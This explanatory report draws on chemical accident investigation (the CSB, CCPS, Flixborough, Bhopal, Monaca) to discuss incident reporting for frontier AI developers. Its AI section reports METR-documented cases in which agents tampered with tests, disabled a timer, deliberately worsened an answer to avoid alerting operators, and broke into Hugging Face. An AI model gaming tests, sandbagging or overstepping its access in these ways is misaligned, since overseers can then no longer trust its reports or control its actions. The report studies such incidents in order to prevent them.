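# Incident investigation and lesson sharing among frontier AI developers, with chemical process safety as the model

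## What do incident investigation and lesson sharing involve?

Incident investigation means finding out why an accident happened. Lesson sharing means passing the findings to people who run similar equipment elsewhere, so that they can change it before they have the same accident. The chemical industry has done both for about half a century, through government investigators, engineering institutions and bodies that companies fund themselves. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them), have no permanent equivalent. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking even close calls, which mature high-risk industries track routinely.

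Sharing lessons matters partly because serious accidents are rare at any one site. *The Role of the Chemical Safety Board in Preventing Chemical Accidents* (Poje and Rosenthal, 2001) gives figures for 14,500 American facilities that had to file risk plans with the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999. Just over 1,100 of them reported accidents for the years 1994 to 1999, about 1,900 in all. Anything managers at the other facilities, more than nine in ten, learned in those years about how such plants explode or leak came mostly from accidents elsewhere.

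### Terms, and an example

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous substances. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out a task over many steps.

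People who write about AI disagree about how broadly to define "incident". In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) count events that directly or indirectly cause harm, such as an agent leaking private information after an attacker feeds it hidden instructions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes events that nearly caused harm, while the laws that require developers to report incidents use narrower definitions. An agent that breaks out of a test environment but damages nothing is therefore an incident only under a broad definition.

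A root cause is the underlying reason for an accident's immediate cause. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes guiding principles on chemical accidents, offers a practical test, which is that correcting a root cause should prevent the same accident or a similar one from happening again.

The explosion at Flixborough, in north Lincolnshire, England, shows how much an accident's immediate cause can differ from its root causes. On 1 June 1974 a pipe burst at the Nypro chemical plant and released a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, which exploded with the force of at least 15 tonnes of TNT. The blast killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The pipe was a makeshift bypass, installed after one of six linked reactors cracked two months earlier. Managers had decided to remove the reactor and connect its neighbours so that production could continue. According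 to Turney (2024), in *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today*, staff drew the connecting piece in chalk on the workshop floor, made it in about 30 hours and propped it on scaffolding. Nobody calculated the turning force that internal pressure would exert on the kinked pipe, or consulted the manufacturer of the flexible bellows at either end.

The official inquiry also looked at the company, so its lessons went beyond making better pipes. The company's mechanical engineer had left for another job, and an electrical engineer without the training to judge the design was coordinating maintenance. The site had no procedure for checking a modification before putting it into service. The people at the meeting where the bypass was chosen concentrated on restarting production as quickly as possible. One engineer there had doubts about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked, but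 there is no record of anyone acting on them.

Engineers still disagree about what burst the bypass pipe at Flixborough. The inquiry thought the bypass gave way on its own. A fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have come first, according to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator. Laboratory work in 2000 supported another theory, in which water met the hot cyclohexane, flashed to vapour and raised the pressure. Investigators can be right about what to change even when they are unsure of the trigger. Ralph King, the chemist who proposed the water theory, thought that a well-designed plant would probably have survived the surge.

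A recommendation is a specific change that an investigator asks a named recipient to make, and which the recipient may refuse. The OECD advises investigators to address recommendations to people who have both the authority and the resources to act.

### How two disasters produced the CCPS and the CSB

Within months of Flixborough, the Institution of Chemical Engineers launched the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a journal of accidents and their lessons. The first issue carried an article advising every works to check each plant modification, however small, for unforeseen effects on its safety systems. Turney (2014) observes in *Flixborough* that this advice is very close to current practice. By the end of 1974, Britain also had an official advisory committee on major hazards, whose work led to early rules on hazardous sites.

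The American institutions grew out of a worse disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic pesticide ingredient, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction overheated the tank, and a cloud of gas settled over the neighbourhood outside while people slept. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. CSB's *On 30th Anniversary of Fatal Chemical Release that Killed Thousands in Bhopal* (2014) reports 3,800 immediate deaths and many more in later years. AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024) reports 5,000 deaths within 48 hours and up to 20,000 in all.

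In February 1985, industry leaders asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the profession's society in the United States, to lead a joint effort against catastrophic accidents. In March, AIChE founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a nonprofit whose members are companies. CCPS issues guidance but does not regulate. It soon finished its first book, a guide to evaluating hazards, and has published more than 100 since, according to AIChE's *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety* (2025). It had nearly 300 member organisations in 2025, according to CCPS.

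After Bhopal and a run of accidents at American refineries and chemical plants between 1987 and 1989, Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or write rules. Congress modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air and rail crashes. Legislators wanted the investigators separate from the regulators because, as Poje and Rosenthal record, they doubted that an agency would readily admit that its own rules had been too weak to prevent an accident.

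The board then existed only on paper for seven years. Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997) reports that President Clinton signed its funding into law at the start of November 1997. CSB (2023) dates the start of operations to 5 January 1998. Two days later, explosions at a Nevada factory that made boosters for mining explosives killed four workers, giving the new agency a case to investigate. The government's board started work thirteen years after Bhopal, whereas the industry had set up its own body after three months.

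### The five steps

Five things have to happen before one company's accident protects another. Somebody has to notice the event (detection) and tell people beyond the site (reporting). Somebody has to work out the root causes (investigation) and put the findings where outsiders can use them (publication). Finally, somebody at another site has to change something (adoption). All five steps must succeed, so the process can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about one accident in three would protect anyone else.

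Explosions are obvious, but near misses are harder to detect because they leave little evidence beyond the memory of whoever was there. The OECD tells managers to build enough trust that employees will disclose them without fear of blame. Software failures can be even harder to notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When an incident goes undetected, the hazard remains and nobody suspects it.

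A site can learn from an event that it never reports, but patterns across sites are lost when events go unreported. For example, three companies with the same faulty valve may each see one odd failure and think no more about it. Even the United States had this problem in 2001. Poje and Rosenthal explained that several federal agencies each held some accident records, but none held a comprehensive set.

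When companies share reports of incidents they haven't investigated, other companies learn the wrong fix or none. The OECD warns investigators against just listing "human factors" as a cause. They should find out whether the operator was bored, overworked, badly trained, or following a procedure that made no sense. A company that hears only that an operator elsewhere made a mistake can do little except tell its own operators to be careful.

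Publication can also come too late. A vapour cloud exploded at a Shell refinery in Rotterdam in 1968, and Turney notes that a paper on the explosion reached an international symposium only days before Flixborough. The paper probably would not have stopped anyone at Nypro from fitting the bypass. But if it had been read a few years earlier, it might have persuaded somebody to move the control room, which was close to the reactors and had brick walls and a heavy concrete floor above it.

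Lessons save lives when organisations adopt them, and adoption can work very well. In April 1998 two teenagers on an all-terrain vehicle hit the pipework under a propane tank on a turkey farm in Albert City, Iowa, and started a fire. Volunteer firefighters came within 100 feet of the tank, thinking they were safe if they kept clear of its two ends. The tank burst in all directions and killed two of them. The CSB found that their training had not prepared them for such an explosion and asked the two organisations responsible to change their materials, which both did. The Department of Transportation also corrected its emergency guidebook to tell crews to stay away from burning tanks entirely, rather than just from the ends.

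Bhopal shows that an accident's lessons can go unapplied even when every earlier step, including investigation and sharing, has worked. Few accidents have had more publicity, yet more than twenty years later, in 2008, an explosion killed two workers at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found incomplete operator training and procedures there, similar to those at Bhopal. If the vessel that exploded had flown in another direction, pieces of it could have struck piping connected to a tank that held 13,700 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal.

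### Why the question arises for AI

No AI accident has killed people on anything like Bhopal's scale, but investigation is worth discussing now because a few companies build similar systems by similar methods and meet similar failures. For example, developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. When a model cheats undetected, the training rewards the cheating too, as the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes. Any developer that trains this way has the same weakness and could learn about it from a competitor's incident.

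The broadest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information that they had not published. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The method of collection, which METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sets out, matters for reading that number:

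- 18 incidents came from METR's own tests of what the models could do. Staff picked the most interesting after a quick review; they had found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating.
- 24 came from public documents, which METR used an AI agent to search. Anthropic's system cards, the long reports that it publishes about its models, supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3.
- 2 came from participating companies, which shared them anonymously.

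METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours gives examples of the remaining cases. One agent, assigned to make a program run faster, instead tampered with the test and disabled the timer, so the program appeared impossibly fast. Another obtained the answer key for its task, then deliberately made its own answer worse, writing in its reasoning that a perfect score might alert the human operator.

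METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and for deception. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its transcript, which records its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that had successfully erased its traces would have been unlikely to make the list.

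METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found more broadly that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

The count can't be converted to a rate because it doesn't include the total number of tasks attempted. It also can't be used to rank the companies, because nearly half of the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, and that share may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR also warns that public accounts often contain too little detail to grade with confidence, and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The number therefore depends heavily on detection and reporting, the first two of the five steps, which are still largely voluntary or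 improvised for AI.

In July 2026, two months after METR's report, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR then called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. Anthropic investigated separate incidents involving its own models and found a recurring willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, similar to what METR had described across the industry.

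Turning these one-off efforts into a permanent mechanism raises three design questions. The first is mandatory reporting, which covers which incidents a developer must disclose, how fast and to whom, even when it would prefer not to. The second is independence, which depends on who chooses and pays the investigators and whether the developer under investigation can limit what they see. The third is confidentiality, or what a developer may tell investigators in private and how much of that must be disclosed so that competitors can learn from it.

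## How does the US Chemical Safety Board investigate an accident?

One paragraph of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), sets out nearly all of the Chemical Safety Board's (CSB's) powers, and CSB's *Legislative Authority* reprints it. The president appoints five members, one of them as chair, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Candidates need a record in accident reconstruction, safety engineering, toxicology or a similar field. The president can remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, grounds that don't include publishing an unwelcome report.

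### Powers and limits

The board's job is to investigate accidental releases that kill or seriously injure someone or do substantial property damage, and to tell the public the cause or probable cause. Its staff can enter the site after showing their credentials and a written notice. They can inspect records, equipment and controls, and take samples. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents, hear testimony under oath, and order companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions. If a company ignores a request, the chair or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can enforce it as though the EPA had made it.

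The board cannot fine companies, and the only rule it can impose on them is a requirement to report accidents. Its right of entry also depends on actual harm. If a valve sticks and an operator catches it in time, the board cannot use this right to enter the site and find out why. Congress also lets the board research hazards where no accident has happened, but without the same right of entry.

The board's recommendations carry some force because two federal officials must answer those addressed to them. The head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes the workplace safety regulator OSHA, have 180 days to reply formally and in writing. They may reject all or part of a recommendation but must give reasons. The legal provision that requires these replies puts no such duty on companies, trade associations or standards bodies, so the board has to persuade them.

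Congress also tried to keep other officials from interfering with the board's work. No federal agency or court may review the board's reports. When the board sends a budget request to the White House, it sends Congress a copy at the same time, so lawmakers can see the original request before any cuts.

### From the first call to the last vote

A case starts with a notification. Companies must report serious releases to the board or to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills. The center's staff must promptly pass on any report within the board's remit.

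The chair then decides whether to send a team. Under the CSB's *Board Order 028* (2026), its internal rules on who decides what, the chair consults the other members before opening an investigation, but the team can leave without a formal vote. The members can vote to recall the team and cancel the investigation. In a recent case, a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people (Sherwood, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, 2026). A CSB team reached the mill the next day, according to *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's office, 2026).

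The board has to choose its cases because the statute covers every release that kills someone and a small agency cannot investigate them all. But Congress requires it to investigate any release that killed or seriously injured members of the public, or that could have hurt a number of them.

Evidence at a plant doesn't last, because clean-up crews move wreckage and the owner wants to rebuild and restart. Investigators therefore use their inspection powers early to examine and sample the equipment and secure records. In a modern plant, those records include control system data, which can show who sent which command and when.

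Investigators then conduct interviews. The board can compel testimony, but investigators also need operators to volunteer information that nobody would think to subpoena, such as which procedure people skip because it takes too long. Employees and their representatives have the same right to take part in a CSB inspection as in an OSHA inspection.

A team of chemical and mechanical engineers and industrial safety experts works out the causes. The team looks first for what failed physically and then for weaknesses in how the company managed safety, and it drafts recommendations to address what it finds. The board members review the draft, comment on it and vote. The chair can delegate much to staff, but not the approval of reports and recommendations.

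Investigations usually take six to 18 months, according to Sherwood, but some take much longer. A July 2023 explosion at a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, injured no workers, but the final report took more than two and a half years and came out in late February 2026, according to AIHA's *CSB Report Describes Issues That Led to 2023 Ethylene Oxide Release, Explosion* (2026).

Publication does not end the case. Staff follow each recommendation and evaluate what the recipient sends back, and the board votes on its status. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* gives these categories and examples:

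| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response or evaluation | The recipient has sent no substantive reply, or the staff or board have yet to act on it | Shell, on both recommendations after the explosion at Monaca |
| Open, acceptable response or alternate response | The recipient plans something that would meet the objective | The International Code Council, on fire-code changes that the board asked for in 2003 |
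| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has finished, and the result meets the objective | International Molasses Corporation, on warning customers about the temperature at which invert sugar decomposes |
| Closed, acceptable alternative action | The recipient met the objective by another route | Messer, a gas supplier, on safety information for its customers |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board asked | Messer, on joining its customers' hazard reviews |

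The board can close a recommendation even when the recipient has not complied. The website PolicyRisk also lists a closed status for unacceptable action, and another for recommendations that something newer has superseded. The "open" status shows little about progress either. The molasses company finished within months of the board's May 2026 report, whereas the fire-code request dates from March 2003 and is still open, though the board now rates the council's planned response as acceptable. The planned change has not yet protected anybody, but some of the delay may be unavoidable, since a code council has to get many parties to agree, while a company can rewrite its own data sheet.

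### The furnace explosion at Monaca

Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, heats ethane in seven furnaces until it breaks down, or "cracks", into ethylene, which goes into plastics. The reaction leaves a solid carbon residue called coke. Each furnace has a coke trap, a large vertical pipe that catches the residue before it travels further into the plant.

Nobody had cleaned the traps since the plant opened in 2022. In late March 2025, during a planned shutdown, Shell inspected the trap on Furnace 1 and soon decided to clean all seven. According to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026), workers did not finish Furnace 5 until 3 June, when Furnaces 1 to 4 were already cracking ethane again.

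To make the work safe, Shell had closed two motor-operated valves, one behind the other, on the line between Furnace 5 and a quench tower, where the hot gas cools. If one valve opened by mistake, the other would still hold the gas back.

On the afternoon of 4 June, Shell was returning the furnace to service. A process control engineer who had never done this task accidentally opened both valves at once. Gas from the four working furnaces flowed backwards out of the tower and into the firebox of Furnace 5, where the pilot flames were lit. About six minutes later, the furnace exploded. The blast ruptured a firebox wall and started a fire, and 15 employees evacuated. Nobody was hurt. Shell put the damage at $95 million, nearly seven times what the CSB spends in a year. The accident fell within the board's remit only because of the damage.

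*Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarises a CSB investigation that examined both an engineer's error and the conditions that led to it. The probable cause was the opening of two valves, which let gas reach a lit furnace. Shell had given the job to an engineer with limited knowledge of the process, and the screen made a mistake likely. It showed three nearly identical valves on a single logic diagram, with tags that differed only in the last digit, and had no confirmation step to catch a wrong choice. An industry standard from 2015 already called for clearer displays and for methods of avoiding such errors.

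Shell had already identified the backflow of cracked gas as a potentially fatal explosion hazard in its own hazard studies. To prevent it, Shell relied on 11 controls, all of them administrative, meaning that they worked only if people knew the procedures and followed them. An engineered control, such as an interlock that keeps a second valve shut while the pilots are burning, works even if nobody remembers it. The company that licensed the furnace design, Selas Linde North America, had provided engineered controls against backflow that operators could use from a panel in the field, but Shell had not set up the panel for use when reopening the two valves.

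All eleven controls depended on the person doing the task knowing what the procedures were for, so they gave less protection than they would have if they failed independently. Someone who is new to a task and does not know this can bypass several controls at once, so a twelfth procedure would probably have added very little.

The board's two recommendations follow from this. In the first, the board asks Shell to review its hazard analysis for the whole cracking unit and identify the hazards that only administrative controls address. Where such a hazard could cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, Shell should add an engineered control or an inherently safer design. In the second, the board asks for an engineered control against backflow in every mode of furnace operation. Neither recommendation mentions the valve screen, although a physical barrier to backflow would make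 a wrong command there much less dangerous.

Both recommendations went only to Shell Polymers Monaca. The licensor received none, and neither did other companies that operate similar furnaces, which have to find the report and draw their own conclusions. The board has addressed more organizations in other cases. After a reactor ruptured at Givaudan Sense Colour in Kentucky in November 2024, it also wrote to the molasses company in the table above and to the Corn Refiners Association. A sugar ingredient had decomposed in the reactor, and the board wanted the association to alert members that make corn syrup.

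The CSB's final report on the Monaca explosion is dated 16 September 2026, a little over 15 months after the accident, according to the agency's case page, *Accident* (2026). Shell repaired Furnace 5 and put it back into service about seven months after the explosion, so the furnace ran for about eight months before the public could read the board's final conclusions.

### Money and empty seats

The statute protects the board's reports from interference, but the board has been short of money, which comes from Congress, and of members, whom only the president can nominate.

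The board's budget is about $14 million a year. The White House has proposed closing the agency in all six budgets of the two Trump presidencies. Its fiscal year 2026 proposal included about $844,000 to close the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025). The House bill included $8.2 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill with $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. Congress settled on $14 million in a January 2026 law.

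The same dispute over the board's funding arose for 2027. The president requested no money, and a House subcommittee proposed about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*. Then the tank at Longview ruptured. Eight days later, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment from the local representative, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, that restored the full $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). It is hard to know whether the amendment would have passed without 11 deaths in a committee member's district.

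Congress had not settled the board's 2027 funding by early December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the bill on 12 November, but neither chamber had finished the annual spending bills by the end of that month. A stopgap law was keeping agencies open until 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) describes the stopgap bills as continuing funding at 2026 levels, with specified exceptions. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) thought another temporary extension was the most likely next step. The board has money for now, but an investigation opened today could easily outlast the funding Congress has promised.

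The empty seats may be the more serious problem. Since July 2025, the board has had only two of its five members, Sylvia Johnson and the chair, Steve Owens. They must agree on every vote, because a tie means no action. The board last had all five members in 2011. In a May 2026 report, the EPA's Inspector General, who also oversees the CSB, listed the vacancies among the CSB's top management challenges. The Inspector General warned that a single remaining member could approve a budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026).

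The board fixed that weakness within weeks. Its order of 23 June 2026 lets a lone member approve reports, recommendations and changes of status until a second member arrives. If the board has no members, a designated employee can keep the agency running, but nobody can give those approvals. Investigators could still collect evidence and draft reports, but the board could not publish them.

The board could soon have no members. The Senate confirmed both current members in 2021 for five-year terms, which end in 2026 or early 2027 depending on when each took office, and the statute does not let members stay on until a successor arrives. A president could therefore stop the board's work by leaving the seats empty, without dismissing anyone or persuading Congress to cut its funding.

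The board came close to this in Trump's first term. It was down to one member in 2020, and it built up a backlog of cases going back to 2016, which it cleared only in December 2023. The board had internal problems as well as neglect from outside. Safety+Health's *House committee seeks information on Chemical Safety Board management challenges* reports that members of Congress cited the Inspector General's findings of too few investigators and tensions among board members.

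The agency has survived partly because the industry it investigates supports it. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association whose members include ExxonMobil and 3M, lobbied both the White House and Congress to keep it, and called its reports a valuable resource. Companies may prefer an investigator that cannot fine them, but the United Steelworkers, whose members work in these plants and have no reason to want a harmless investigator, also argued for the board. The board gives both groups detailed public accounts of other companies' failures, and they would struggle to produce these accounts themselves.

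### Should the regulator investigate instead?

The White House gave the broadcaster OPB two reasons for closing the board: that it is "an unconstitutional independent agency" outside the president's proper control, and that it duplicates the EPA and OSHA. The board can't answer the constitutional objection with good engineering, because that objection is about who controls the agency, but the claim of duplication is easier to test.

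Both OSHA and the CSB investigated a fatal fire at a BP-Husky refinery in Ohio in 2022. OSHA examined whether BP had broken safety rules, and proposed more than $156,000 in penalties after finding that the company had failed to meet required process safety procedures. The CSB looked for ways to prevent another fire, and recommended that refineries adopt policies for managing chemical overflows.

Other countries leave both jobs to the regulator. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive inspects hazardous plants, investigates accidents at them and prosecutes companies. There is a good case for this, because inspectors may already know the site, the company deals with one set of investigators, and an inspector who finds a dangerous valve can order the company to fix it. The CSB can only recommend a fix and then wait, for more than two decades in the case of the fire code.

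One reason to separate the investigator from the regulator is that the regulator makes mistakes too, which lawmakers had in mind when they created the CSB. The regulator's duty to reply within 180 days makes sense only if the criticism comes from outside the agency. An investigator who isn't preparing a prosecution can also spend time on failures that break no rule. At Monaca, an inspector checking for compliance might have stopped after finding 11 written controls.

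Supporters of separation also expect people to speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them. That is plausible, but US law limits this benefit by making the board's records available to the EPA and the Labor Department, including trade secrets when officials need them for their work. An engineer who admits a mistake to the CSB therefore cannot be sure that a regulator will never read the interview.

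The American split between investigator and regulator seems worthwhile, at least for finding causes. It costs $14 million a year and means some interviews are repeated, but it allows the investigator to say publicly that the regulator's rules were the problem. Britain can get the same independence from a special inquiry, as it did after Flixborough, but ministers have to decide each time to hold one.

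## How do lessons reach other chemical plants, and do accidents become rarer?

The CSB addressed its recommendations on the Monaca explosion to Shell alone, so engineers who run similar furnaces at other companies have to learn about them some other way. The main routes are a one-page monthly bulletin for plant operators, a confidential database for companies, a subscription journal and a European government database. These routes reach different people and differ in how much secrecy a company gives up.

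### Who writes, who reads and who pays

The Process Safety Beacon has the widest distribution. Each month CCPS, the industry's own safety body, publishes a single page for operators about real accidents and how to prevent similar ones. The Beacon is free and available in more than 40 languages. Companies often use it in training, and CCPS encourages people to copy it for teaching. CCPS estimates its distribution at one million readers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the page or did anything differently afterwards.

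CCPS also runs the Process Safety Incident Database (PSID), where companies write up their own accidents and near misses for each other. According to CCPS's *Participation in PSID*, any member company can join, but governments and regulators cannot. A company administrator has to approve each report. The system then replaces the company's identity with a number, and CCPS normally keeps no record of who sent it.

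The remaining information is fairly detailed. According to CCPS's *PSID Tutorial*, the required fields in the older version of the database include a full description, the lessons learned, the changes made, the chemicals and equipment involved, and the financial loss. The year of the accident and the contributing factors in how the company managed safety are optional. A reader may therefore learn what the company changed but not which management failure made the change necessary.

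The arrangement depends on secrecy. A 2008 version of the participants' contract states that the project could not attract anyone without strict confidentiality. Under that contract, CCPS divided the running costs among the participants according to their size and likely use, and had an antitrust monitor at every meeting to keep competitors to technical topics. Participants may use the contents only inside their own companies, and CCPS's *Project Scope* forbids them to discuss the contents with outsiders without CCPS's written consent. Small firms that do not belong to CCPS do not benefit from the project.

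Even with these protections, companies contribute few incidents. CCPS asks each participant for at least one a year, and in 2025 the database held just over 875. It was already running in 2008, so that averages little more than 50 a year, while CCPS now has nearly 300 members. The comparison is rough because some members don't take part and the membership used to be smaller. But anonymity doesn't seem to be enough to get companies to write up incidents, which still takes someone's time.

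The *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) started after Flixborough, is closer to a professional journal. Practitioners send in case studies, and IChemE's *Submit material* also invites accounts of near misses. The author and the plant can stay unnamed. IChemE's *What is the Loss Prevention Bulletin (LPB)?* describes anonymity as a founding principle, meant to let companies share lessons without embarrassment or recrimination.

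A panel of about 20 specialists reviews 50 to 60 papers a year for the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (*LPB*) and publishes most of them. Allford, a panel member, writes in *LPB* that an excellent draft can be published within three to six months, and that one of the most common faults is to present the facts without explaining why they matter to readers at other sites. The bulletin comes out six times a year. IChemE members can read it online as part of their membership, while IChemE's *Subscribe to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (LPB)* gives a price of £628 for anyone else. Subscribers also need permission to pass articles on to non-subscribers, which is an odd restriction for a publication meant to spread warnings, although the editing has to be paid for.

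All three of these depend on volunteers, but EU law requires national authorities to report major accidents at sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to the European Union's database, eMARS. *About eMARS*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces the system to a 1982 directive. The database also accepts near misses, and authorities in some countries outside the EU contribute reports. Eionet's *Seveso major accident reporting Data Model* marks which fields authorities must fill in and which stay confidential. The public can read the fields that aren't confidential for free, and governments bear the cost. The European Environment Agency took over the database from the Joint Research Centre in January 2026.

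Compulsory reporting can be slow. When Wood, of the Joint Research Centre, presented figures from eMARS, her latest five-year average ended in 2018 because authorities were still submitting reports for 2019 to 2021. The Beacon is more useful to an operator who needs to know about a faulty valve this month.

### One page about leaks

The December 2025 issue of AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2025) is about leaks, or more exactly "loss of primary containment", meaning that a substance has escaped from the pipe, tank or vessel that should hold it. It retells three accidents from earlier Beacons on a single page, without naming any company.

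In the first accident, a four-inch pipe carrying liquid ammonia corroded and leaked. Water had soaked into poor insulation, which sped up the corrosion and hid it. Inspectors had checked part of the piping during the previous shutdown but not this section. In the second, a worker at an oilfield pumping station closed one valve on a pump and partly closed another, but did not lock out the power. The pump started automatically and released water containing hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. The alarm failed, and two people died. In the third, a delivery driver connected a hose from a sulfuric acid tank to a tank of bleach, and the mixture gave off a cloud containing chlorine. Poor labels and an inconsistent unloading procedure had made the mistake easy to make.

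Below the stories come two short lists. "Did You Know?" has four facts, among them that leaks often have warning signs such as severe corrosion or valves without caps. "What Can You Do?" has five jobs:

- watch for leaks during rounds and report them promptly;
- put barricades around a leak until somebody has identified the material and stopped it;
- report missing or damaged insulation;
- point out leaks that keep occurring in the same place or with the same material;
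- bring up past leaks when the site reviews its hazards.

An operator can do nearly all of this on the next shift without asking for money or permission. The lesson from the ammonia accident, for instance, has become an instruction to report damaged insulation. That is a good use of one page, but it leaves out why the company's inspection plan, which operators don't write, missed that section of pipe. A CSB investigator would spend months on that question.

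The page covers the other two accidents less well. The five jobs don't include locking out a pump before working on it or checking a label before connecting a hose. The original issues, from 2021 and 2023, gave each of those accidents a full page. With three accidents on one page, the advice covers only what they have in common.

### What a closed recommendation means

The CSB's own tally of its recommendations is the most convenient measure of whether lessons take hold. By August 2026 the CSB had issued 1,054 recommendations and closed 927 of them, or 88%, leaving 127 open. In May, 116 of 1,035 had been open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). The number open grew over the summer because the board issued 19 new recommendations and closed only eight.

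The 88% closure rate may overstate how much was learned, because it measures how recipients responded, and the response may be a document. In 2007, a propane fire injured four workers at Valero's McKee refinery in Texas. It spread so fast that operators couldn't reach the valves to cut off the fuel. The board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, which also writes technical standards, to include valves that workers could shut from a distance in two of its standards.

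API thought the request unsuitable for those standards, which concern fire protection. It added some language to one of them and more to a third standard. In 2016 the board closed the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative action". CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* states that API had not met the exact wording and that following the guidance remained voluntary. The board accepted the changes because the fire would probably have been contained if Valero had followed the new text, and it did not need to know whether any refinery had since bought a valve.

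### Remote isolation valves

The later history of those valves is the best evidence that closing a recommendation does not necessarily prevent an accident. A remote isolation valve lets an operator stop a leak from a control room or another safe place. Without one, the operator may have to walk into a cloud of flammable vapour to close a valve by hand.

The idea was not obscure. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, recommended these valves in a company newsletter in 1969, after reports of three fatal explosions on three continents. In a September 1975 article, he addressed the objection that no plant can afford one on everything that might leak. He proposed fitting them where a leak was especially likely, or would be very large or impossible to stop.

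A month before that article appeared, a fire at the Gulf Oil refinery in Philadelphia killed eight firefighters. A damaged tank was feeding the fire at least 500 gallons of naphtha a minute. Firefighters pushed a rowboat through an enclosure flooded with hot crude oil, foam and water to shut the valve by hand. In 2019, when the refinery had a different owner, a pipe elbow burst in a unit that had no remote valves to cut off the flow. The explosions caused an estimated $750 million of damage, and the refinery closed permanently.

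CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024) examines that accident and five others between 2005 and 2019. The first was at a Formosa Plastics plant in Texas, where a forklift towing a trailer hit a propylene line and 16 workers were injured. The board asked CCPS for guidance on remote isolation, CCPS wrote it, and the board closed the recommendation in 2008. The second was the Valero fire. The other four happened in 2019, after the board had closed both recommendations.

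A CCPS book published in 2003, before the first of the six accidents, contains a flow chart for deciding whether equipment needs a remote valve, with questions about how much material the equipment holds and how flammable or toxic that material is. The board then applied the chart to all six accidents and found that every system should have had effective remote isolation.

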